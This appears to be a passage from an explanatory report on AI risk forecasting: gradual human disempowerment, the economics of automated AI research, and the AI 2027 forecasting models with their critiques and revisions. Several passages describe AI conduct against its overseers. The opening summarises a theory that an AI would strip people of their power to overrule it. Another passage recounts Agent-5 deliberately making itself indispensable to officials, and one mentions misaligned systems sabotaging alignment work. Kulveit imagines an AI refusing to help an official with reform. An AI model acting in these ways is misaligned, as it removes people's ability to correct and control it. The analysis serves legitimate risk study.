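*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI with no rivals could reach the same end state, even if it had to protect human welfare. People's power to overrule the AI would hinder it whatever its goal, and taking that power away would reduce their welfare only slightly. They would keep their formal authority, but it would no longer have any effect. The result is theoretical and concerns a rational agent. It brings the gradual accounts closer to stories about one AI system.

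### Whether AI would warn people

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He considers it about ten times less likely that everyone would lose power despite the technical alignment problem being solved.

One of his reasons is that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. With aligned AI, they would have truthful assistants to warn them that they were heading for disaster, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Ryan Greenblatt made a similar objection when the paper came out. He expected people to ask their AI systems which forms of government would leave humans powerless, and to avoid those.

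Kulveit replied that the most important AI systems will serve institutions rather than the people who run them, and that even chief executives and prime ministers often serve their organisations more than they direct them. He imagined an AI telling an official that the country needed radical government reform to avoid disempowerment, then refusing to help because destabilising the government would be illegal.

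Another co-author accepted that the warnings might be accurate, but thought that if agreeing to stop a race was too difficult, people could "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". The AI industry offers some support for this, as companies already race to build systems that their own leaders call dangerous. Truthful AI would do much more to correct ignorance of the risks than to stop rivals from racing.

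Davidson also wrote the most persuasive version of the thesis he could. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several groups of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are slightly misaligned, and the companies that use them most freely do best. People adopt beliefs that justify their actions, for example that AI systems deserve resources of their own, and they prefer assistants that play down the long-term danger. More careful people use AI less and own a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

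### Whether owners would stay in charge

Even without wages, some people would own shares, land and AI systems. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If the systems earn wages, companies could make so many copies that wages would fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Wealth would become very concentrated, but it would still belong to humans. In 2021, Christiano had similarly asked Critch at what point a fully automated company that is aligned with its shareholders would start using its resources against them.

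The paper replies that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and that someone who loses their savings when no jobs exist can't earn them back. Investing is also hard in an economy that is changing very fast. In 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

Kulveit added that wealth doesn't guarantee influence over culture. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have little money but affect political discussion in the United States. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, which weakens the comparison.

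Duvenaud, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, used the example of kings, who once owned everything and had absolute power but became figureheads who receive a very small part of their country's wealth. Kulveit made the same comparison in replies, and a reader objected that this change took a great deal of violence. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and later kings gave up power partly to avoid the same fate. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like an AI takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in the rest. It still shows that formal ownership can outlast control, but it is poor evidence that control can be lost without violence.

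Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that nobody organises effective opposition in the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes many smaller harms from AI that add up until society collapses. He argues that every feedback loop in both accounts makes things worse. He expects people to react to AI before it arrives, much as customers who believe a rumour about a bank can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Those reactions could speed AI up, stop it or start a serious conflict.

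This is a fair criticism of the forecast, though it doesn't show that opposition would succeed. In Critch's third version, some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. People also have more chance to organise during a decline that takes 30 years than during one that takes three.

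### If AI research speeds up

The decline begins when AI can do most jobs better than people, and faster AI research would bring that date forward. If the progress multiplier were 10 and algorithms supplied half of AI progress, ten years of progress would take less than two. The decline itself would speed up much less, because companies would still have to reorganise, parliaments would have to change laws, and robots would need factories.

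Automating AI research could also cause a different disaster before humans gradually lose control. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after AI takes over coding, when most companies and governments still depend on people. Agent-5 then makes itself indispensable to officials. This resembles what Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it takes a couple of months and Agent-5 does it on purpose. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that other disasters could come earlier and faster. He thinks the gradual problem would remain if humanity survived them, and he knows of no good solution to it.

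If the AI systems doing the research are well aligned, fast research could prevent the decline. Davidson expects millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed during the slow process. In five years, each copy would do over 500 years of thinking. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for that long. Systems aligned enough to help would make their successors better aligned, while badly misaligned ones would sabotage the work, as in the takeover stories. He allows for an exception in which the technical problem is solved but people choose not to make AI truthful or loyal to human interests.

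One of the paper's authors agreed that faster progress would be "a good objection" to the scenario's plausibility. As he summarised it, the argument assumes a long period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment or cooperation. He still thought that aligning civilisation might be a separate problem from aligning AI. He imagined a government whose factions argue over whether its AI should pursue world peace or national interests. They give the AI a confused mixture of aims and never achieve global cooperation.

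AI researchers could suggest better treaties and voting systems, but faster research doesn't remove the conflicts of interest among the people who would have to accept them. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers align a superintelligence by April 2028, and a small committee controls it. It has taken about a year for everyone else to lose much of the bargaining power that came from being needed, and their future depends on what the committee decides.

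## What theory says about how much automation speeds up research

In *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress goes 4 times faster once AI does all the coding, and 50 times faster once each copy is a better researcher than any human. The AI's ability alone doesn't determine these speedups. The same AI could double the speed of research or multiply it by 50, depending on how much work it leaves to people, whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and how fast good ideas run out.

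### The work that AI leaves to people

If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits the total, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes half of research time and AI makes it 100 times faster. The other work still takes 0.5 of the original time and coding now takes 0.005, so research goes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 2 times faster

Speeding up a larger share of the work helps much more:

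| Share of research time that AI makes 100 times faster | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 50 |

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of *AI 2027*, uses this reasoning to dispute the fivefold speedup that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman coder. Engineers spend much of their time on work other than coding, and progress also needs chips and data. To reach a fivefold speedup, AI would therefore have to automate far more than 80% of AI research, or help in other ways, such as choosing better experiments.

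Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that the rule holds only if research keeps needing the same steps in the same amounts. If running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI didn't speed that up, AI could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing more informative experiments. This is a good reply for an AI with excellent research taste, but a superhuman coder may not have any.

### Research with almost free coding

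Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that an AI coder that made coding almost instant would let a company stop sharing its chips among many teams, which it now does to keep the chips busy. They guess that giving the best team all the chips instead of a fifth of them would make its work only about 1.5 times faster today, but about 5 times faster with such a coder, because the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one finished.

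They make a guess for each change of this kind:

| Effect of cheap, fast coding | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| Chips go to the most valuable project first | 1.5 to 3 |
| Teams design smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| AI catches bugs and stops failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Each experiment tests more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Identical copies share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

Multiplying these guesses gives 5.8 (90% range 3.4 to 10), which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5. If every guess were at its low end, the product would be 1.9, about what the simple calculation gives.

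The method may overestimate the speedup. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied it to a superhuman AI researcher, they got a speedup of 417, felt this was too high, and used 25 instead, based mostly on small surveys. They acknowledge the problem, but also note that they left out any help the coder might give in choosing experiments, and that including it would raise the estimate.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

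Most of the gains in the table come from using the same chips better. Aschenbrenner thought AI researchers could use them at least ten times better than people do, but he based this on conversations and examples. Economists analyse the question using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, research has a top speed that more labour cannot raise.

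A standard formula relates the speed of progress to labour L and computing power C, both measured relative to today:

speed = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. When the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows and the speed approaches a fixed ceiling. With computing power held constant, the formula gives:

| Elasticity | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Top speed with unlimited labour |
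|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |

The research institute Epoch AI has argued that the limit is probably low. Because there was no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, it used the one for American manufacturing, about 0.7, and concluded that a software-only acceleration would end before algorithms became ten times more efficient.

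Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research would raise it by many factors of ten. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. They also tend to cover short periods, and businesses find new ways to use plentiful labour over longer ones. A factory might take decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. He finds a top speed below 10 implausible and puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1.

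His other main argument is that research needs experiments rather than chips as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are close in size to the largest models, which grow as fast as efficiency. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than before, yet algorithms haven't improved more slowly. This is strong evidence against the extreme view that progress stops without more large experiments. But the number of researchers also grew, which could have hidden a milder limit.

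In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate using data on AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy many more chips per employee when chips become cheap relative to wages, then chips and people are good substitutes. By this measure the elasticity was 2.58. With that value in the formula above, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise the speed of research to about 330 times today's.

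Whitfill and Wu then measured experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that labour couldn't replace them. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more large experiments.

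The two results come from the same 27 data points, so the answer depends entirely on what counts as an experiment. The data on computing power used for research are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu applied a single ratio to every company and every year. That ratio came from one report that OpenAI used a third as much computing power for research as for training in 2024.

Small experiments may be able to replace large ones for some kinds of discovery but not others. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes research suggesting that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. The Transformer offers some support for both sides. Its inventors needed only eight chips, but it helps far more at large scale than at small scale, so a company that ran only small experiments might have underrated it.

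Data could also run short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. Companies already avoid this limit in mathematics and coding, where a model can learn from its own attempts because a program can check them. Much AI research is similar, since an AI can test whether a change makes training faster. Forethought adds that getting the same ability from less data is, by definition, a software improvement.

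This works less well for skills that an AI can't practise in a data centre. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo, which parked its driverless cars next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco and found that they honked at one another in the middle of the night, a problem nobody had thought to test for. In *AI 2027* the AIs become superhuman at everything from biology to business in a few months, which leaves almost no time for such surprises to emerge.

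### When ideas get harder to find

Chips aside, each improvement uses up an idea, and the next one is usually harder to find. A simple model sets this against the growing number of AI researchers. Let S be the level of a company's software, meaning how much AI work it gets from a fixed number of chips, and suppose that AI does all the research. When S doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. That multiplies the pace of progress by 2^a, where *a* measures the returns to research effort. But the remaining ideas are also harder, which divides the pace by 2^b. The percentage growth rate of S is therefore proportional to

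S^(a − b)

The usual condition for a software intelligence explosion is that *a*/*b* is above 1, which means each doubling of S takes less time than the last. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 93%, as long as the one before. With *a* = 0.4 and the same *b*, each takes about 107% as long, and progress gradually slows.

The difference takes time to show. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. If the first takes a month, all ten take about 7.5 months when a = 0.6 and 14 months when a = 0.4. In theory, the explosion fizzles out when a = 0.4, but a thousandfold improvement in 14 months would still be extraordinary. For a story that ends within a year or two, the speed at which automated research starts can matter as much as whether a/b is slightly above or below 1.

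When a/b is above 1, the model also implies that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, about 15 months if each takes 93% as long as the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. He shows that it would require the rounds in which one AI system builds or improves the next to keep getting shorter, approaching zero length quickly enough. If no round can take less than, say, three months, there are at most four rounds a year, and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

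Chan and colleagues say large training runs currently take three months or more. A company could shorten the round by improving one model repeatedly, as OpenBrain does with its daily updates to Agent-2, but each round would still take some minimum time. Ord's result rules out only the most extreme kind of growth, and progress can still be faster than exponential when rounds have a fixed length. He also warns that bigger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the harm done by weaker ones.

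### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers estimate a/b from the past, when humans did the research. They compare how many times software efficiency doubled with how many times research effort doubled. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, a/b is roughly 1.5.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) at Epoch AI made such estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% range for language models, 1.1 to 3.2, is the only one entirely above 1. The other two are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7.

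They also tried figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, computing power about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending. In logarithms, that makes the ratio

1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

All these estimates come from years when computing power and staff grew together, but in a software intelligence explosion only labour grows. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour supplies a third of research input, as the OpenAI figures suggest, every estimate should be cut to a third, which puts all the central values below 1. This is the same disagreement about chips, and it affects the answer more than the choice of field or data does. The adjustment uses an elasticity of exactly 1, so it doesn't assume a hard ceiling. Davidson thinks the returns to software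 research are comfortably high enough for an explosion in this case.

Davidson has worked on these estimates with Daniel Eth and Thomas Houlden at Forethought. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, his best guess for the ratio fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by 2025. He mainly measures how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old model, then doubles the result to allow for new abilities gained from the same computing power.

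Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling isn't enough. An old method might never match a new one, just as Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without beating the best computer programs. Their figure is about 4. They assume that reaching an AI as good as a typical researcher takes 10 years of research effort, and that people alone would need 5 more years to reach a superhuman researcher, whose work is worth five times as much. Effort would then grow by about 0.6 doublings and the value of the labour by 2.3, a ratio of about 4. If people needed 10 more years instead of 5, the ratio would be 2.3. The inputs are guesses about AI that doesn't exist yet, so this is much weaker evidence than the estimates from past data, although it tries to count something those estimates leave out.

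Chan and colleagues used the averages for Epoch's three fields, a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, to calculate how fast an explosion would go. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from recent estimates that software efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, they find that progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

The calculation leaves out any shortage of chips or data. It also uses an unusually high *a* of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Economists normally assume that *a* is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If *a* were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. If *a* were cut to a third, as Ho and Whitfill's adjustment implies, each doubling would take almost 1.5 times as long as the last, and the fifth doubling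 would take about 20 months.

The underlying data are all poor, and their errors push the estimated ratio in different directions. Counts of papers on language models miss ideas from other fields, such as the residual connection, which came from computer vision. If academic research grew more slowly than research inside companies, including it would raise the ratio. Including the improvements made after a model's initial training, most of which the estimates ignore, would also raise it. But some of the progress credited to better algorithms may have happened only because models were getting bigger, which would lower the ratio once computing power stopped growing. Economists designed the economic model behind these estimates for economies in which research staff and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, not for a thousandfold increase in researchers.

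### Who expects an explosion

Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the shortage of chips. He defines this as software becoming at least 100,000 times more efficient in under a year without more hardware. That gain would take ten years at Aschenbrenner's trend rate of algorithmic progress, so Davidson thinks Aschenbrenner's scenario of a decade of progress in one year is possible but less likely than not. Kokotajlo and Lifland are more confident and expect the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence to take about a year, even with a fixed supply of chips.

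Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett at Epoch expect the ratio to be near or below 1 once chips and data are counted, or to fall below 1 soon after an explosion begins, so that software improves less than tenfold. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert expects AI to become reliable at many tasks and far better than people at writing code and finding bugs, but he expects software development as a whole to remain under largely the same constraints.

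They also differ on how much software can still improve. GATE, an economic model from Epoch, has a default limit of 10,000 times today's software efficiency, or about 13 more doublings. Davidson's default limit is a trillion times, or about 40 doublings. Chan and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speedup takes 8.5 doublings, so one could happen even under Epoch's limit if the ratio held up, but progress would hit the limit soon afterwards.

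Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence and serious enough that governments should prepare now. They think AI's productivity gains haven't yet reached the level where progress would sustain itself, but that the newest systems are probably getting close. The co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson is also a co-author, so the paper isn't independent support for his view.

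A decade of very fast technological progress could happen without a software explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts new chips as well as better algorithms, and estimates that the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow about 25-fold a year. It argues that if growth continued at this rate once AI matched the research effort of all human scientists, a century of technological progress would take less than ten years. That would be much slower than the progress in *AI 2027*, but still much faster than governments are used to.

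Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments instead. Companies could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers, or check how often methods that work on small models also work on large ones. The second test requires enough chips to train a frontier model, so only a few companies could run it, and those companies are already automating their own research.

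## The forecasting models behind AI 2027 and their revisions

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published forecasts based on numerical assumptions about chips and ideas alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025, and have revised them several times since. Their timelines forecast estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, and their takeoff forecast estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence.

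### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In the takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. They list the milestones that follow and estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next with no help from AI and no extra chips. They then divide these times by the progress multiplier, which rises from one milestone to the next.

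One of the milestones, the superintelligent AI researcher, is an AI that exceeds a company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the company's typical researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give each bracketed range in the table an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Forecast date | Date in the story |
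|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

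The multiplier keeps rising while the AIs cross a gap, so dividing by a single number would give the wrong answer. Suppose it rises smoothly from *a* to *b*, growing by the same percentage with each bit of progress. A gap that would take humans N years then takes

N × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the first gap this is

4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.4 years

or about five months. The median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation is 0.3 years, a little shorter because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

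The same formula gives 0.3 years for the second gap and 0.16 for the third, which match the simulation's medians. Over all three gaps, the AIs therefore do 118 years of human research in about ten months. Each gap would take humans roughly five times as long as the one before, but the multiplier grows faster, averaging about 10 over the first gap, 64 over the second and 600 over the third.

The superhuman coder has a multiplier of 4 in the story and 5 in the forecast. Starting the forecast from 4 would add only about three weeks to its first gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain similar differences in the dates by saying that they kept adjusting their forecasts after they had fixed the events of the story.

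### Where the numbers come from

Almost every input to the forecast is a judgement. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might still lack. If it needs only better training exercises, they think humans could supply them in about two years. If those exercises take much more computing power, or if research skill requires a scientific advance such as learning from far less data, they guess it would take about five years. They point out that AI research overcame many comparable obstacles in the past decade.

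The 19 years follow from their assumption, used earlier to estimate the returns to research, that it takes 10 years of effort to reach an AI as good as a typical researcher and 5 more to reach a superhuman one. That second step multiplies total effort by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The gap to the next milestone is twice as large, so total effort has to grow by 1.5 × 1.5, to about 34 years, which is 19 more than 15. If the second step took 10 years instead of 5, the same reasoning would give 60 years instead of 19, and the AIs would take about 11 months to cross the gap instead of three and a half.

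The multiplier of 25 comes mainly from small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland started by imagining that every researcher works 30 times faster, which leaves each with a thirtieth of the chips per hour of thought. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers typically said that having a tenth of their chips would slow them to 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for people at leading companies, and extended it to 22% for a thirtieth of the chips. (Their formula actually gives 26%, a small difference.) Thirty times 22% is about 7. They then multiplied by 3 for having many more researchers, by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, and by about a half because identical copies share blind spots:

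7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

The 2.5 comes from eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being typical, and their median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company is halfway between the two and took the square root. The same friends attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone. The superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, which gives a further factor of about 10 and a multiplier of 250. The friends' estimates therefore affect every multiplier from the superhuman researcher onwards.

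The ranges in the table are wide, but they leave out uncertainty about the multipliers, which the simulation keeps fixed while varying the human-only times. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this as a limitation, along with their assumption that computing power doesn't grow. Still, the model gives at least a 10% chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive this century, even with a superhuman coder arriving in 2027.

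Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated the second gap at 11.5 human-only years, shorter than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but expected AI to take a year to cross it instead of 0.3 years. That implies an average multiplier of roughly 11 rather than 64, which is still a large speedup but much smaller than the story has at that stage. Without a large multiplier, the story's nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would become years.

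### The timelines forecast and titotal's critique

The scenario's 2027 date is older than the model that supports it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives that median as 2027. Kokotajlo moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of modelling by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, but the scenario kept the 2027 date.

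Lifland and Jurkovic relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates a "time horizon" for each model. An 80% time horizon of one hour means the model succeeds at 80% of the coding tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. In the simpler version of the timelines forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic extended this trend until it reached the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. In the other version, they predicted when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, and added guesses for how long it would take to go from there to doing real work at an AI company. With Lifland's estimates, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 in the simpler version and December 2028 in the other.

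In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied about half a year later in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

Titotal's main objection concerned the shape of the curve. In 45% of cases, the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the current doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later doublings together take

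4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The starting point doesn't appear in the formula. Titotal noted that an AI able to do only tasks that take 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks.

Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. He also defended the idea that doublings get faster. An AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, growth must eventually exceed any steady exponential. He added that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns to manage a one-year project already has most of the skills it needs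 for a two-year one. He now thinks 45% was too low a probability for doublings getting faster.

These are reasons to expect faster doublings eventually, but they don't show when the acceleration begins. Lifland's intuition is that it becomes substantial when task lengths reach somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. Titotal drew several curves that fitted the measurements about equally well but gave very different forecasts, and the AI Futures Project agreed with that part of the critique.

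Titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI had made past research slower than it would have been without AI, which is impossible by the definition of the multiplier. The cause was a programming error. The code was meant to move gradually from a multiplier of 1.1 to one of 8.5 by increasing the part above 1 by a constant percentage, but it increased the whole multiplier that way. At the halfway point, it gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. Correcting this error alone moved the median date for the superhuman coder nine months later.

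Critics also complained about a widely shared chart that showed a rising curve beside the latest measurements. Kokotajlo and Alexander cited new AI models that landed near the curve as mild support for their forecast. But the curve didn't come from the forecasting model, and it contained an error of its own. The AI Futures Project apologised for the error, and argued that the forecasting model's actual path rose more slowly in 2025, so the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines against that path.

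The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Peter Johnson, another critic, $500 each. After all the corrections, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing errors moved the median by more than two years, which supports titotal's view that the model was less solid than it looked. But a 30% chance of a superhuman coder within about two and a half years would still be alarming, so the shift doesn't show that one is far away.

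The remaining dispute is about how people should use such models. Titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or a good match to existing data, and recommends plans that work whatever happens. Lifland replies that people have to assume something about when AGI will arrive anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school might put the chance of AGI before graduation at 10% and go, while someone who ignores the question is in effect assuming that AGI is far off. Lifland agrees with planning for extreme uncertainty, but says this must include preparing for AGI to arrive soon.

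### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers the period from the present to superintelligence in three stages.

The coding stage ends when a company has an automated coder, meaning it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is an easier standard than the superhuman coder, which also has to be very fast and run in many copies. The model still uses METR's trend, but ties it to effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) instead of calendar time. The milestone therefore comes later if a company's supply of chips or staff grows more slowly, and sooner if AI speeds up the research.

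The next stage covers research taste and ends with a superhuman AI researcher. Its length depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows the work. In the last stage, AIs do all the research and improve themselves until they reach superintelligence or run into diminishing returns.

With Lifland's estimates and every input at its middle value, the old time-horizon model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project accounts for the five years like this:

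| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| The leading company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Progress depends on chips for experiments as well as on labour | 1 year |

The largest item has two causes. The old model ignored that ideas get harder to find, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever. It also overestimated the contribution of AI systems that could do only part of a coder's job, partly because of the error titotal found. If the old model assumes steady exponential growth in time horizons, its date is September 2028 and the difference shrinks to a little over three years. Most of the revision came from correcting the reasoning rather than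 from new evidence about AI.

The new model also has a slower median takeoff. In the old model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of the multiplier took about 70% as long as the last. In the new one, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, assuming middle values and better research taste as the only source of improvement. If the first doubling took a month, five doublings would take less than three months at the old rate and more than seven at the new one. The difference comes mostly from a lower estimate of how fast AI research taste improves, which the team based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other skills.

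The new model allows for an intelligence explosion. In 38% of its simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling faster than the last, and growth in computing power speeds up the others. Lifland puts the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of an automated coder at 30%, and within three years at 60%. These are higher than the model's 26% and 43% because he also expects AI to speed up chip design and manufacturing, which the model leaves out. By his estimates, a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027* is possible but less likely than not.

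Kokotajlo trusted the model more for the date of the automated coder than for what follows. The model contradicted his intuition, which was still that roughly the events of *AI 2027* would happen, a year or two later than in the scenario and without any company getting as far ahead as OpenBrain. He mostly deferred to the model anyway and moved his forecast later.

Several newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction of doom. They had compared 2027, the team's most likely year when it published the story, with the new model's output at middle settings, and one also used the new medians Kokotajlo had posted. Some also mistook the default settings on the model's website, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project published the history of both men's medians to correct this. The dates below are for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive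 tasks, which is roughly how they define AGI. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, when they began the scenario | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when they published it | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
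| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Since 2021, Kokotajlo's median has moved back and forth within a range of about four years, while Lifland's has moved nearly 30 years earlier. They use the same model and most of the same evidence, but their medians were still about four years apart in April 2026, so much of the difference must come from inputs that the evidence doesn't settle.

### METR's model with eight inputs

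In February 2026 METR researcher Thomas Kwa published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which presents a model based on the same ideas but with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa thought the larger model depended far too much on how time horizons grow. Changing the one parameter that sets whether successive doublings get easier could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This is the assumption titotal had criticized.

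Kwa models the share of AI research that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. He doesn't use time horizons. He also chose assumptions that make the forecast progress slower: AI never quite automates all the work, extra effort on automated tasks can't make up for the tasks that humans still do, and research taste isn't modelled separately. Under these assumptions, Amdahl's law makes human labour 100 times as productive when AI does 99% of the work.

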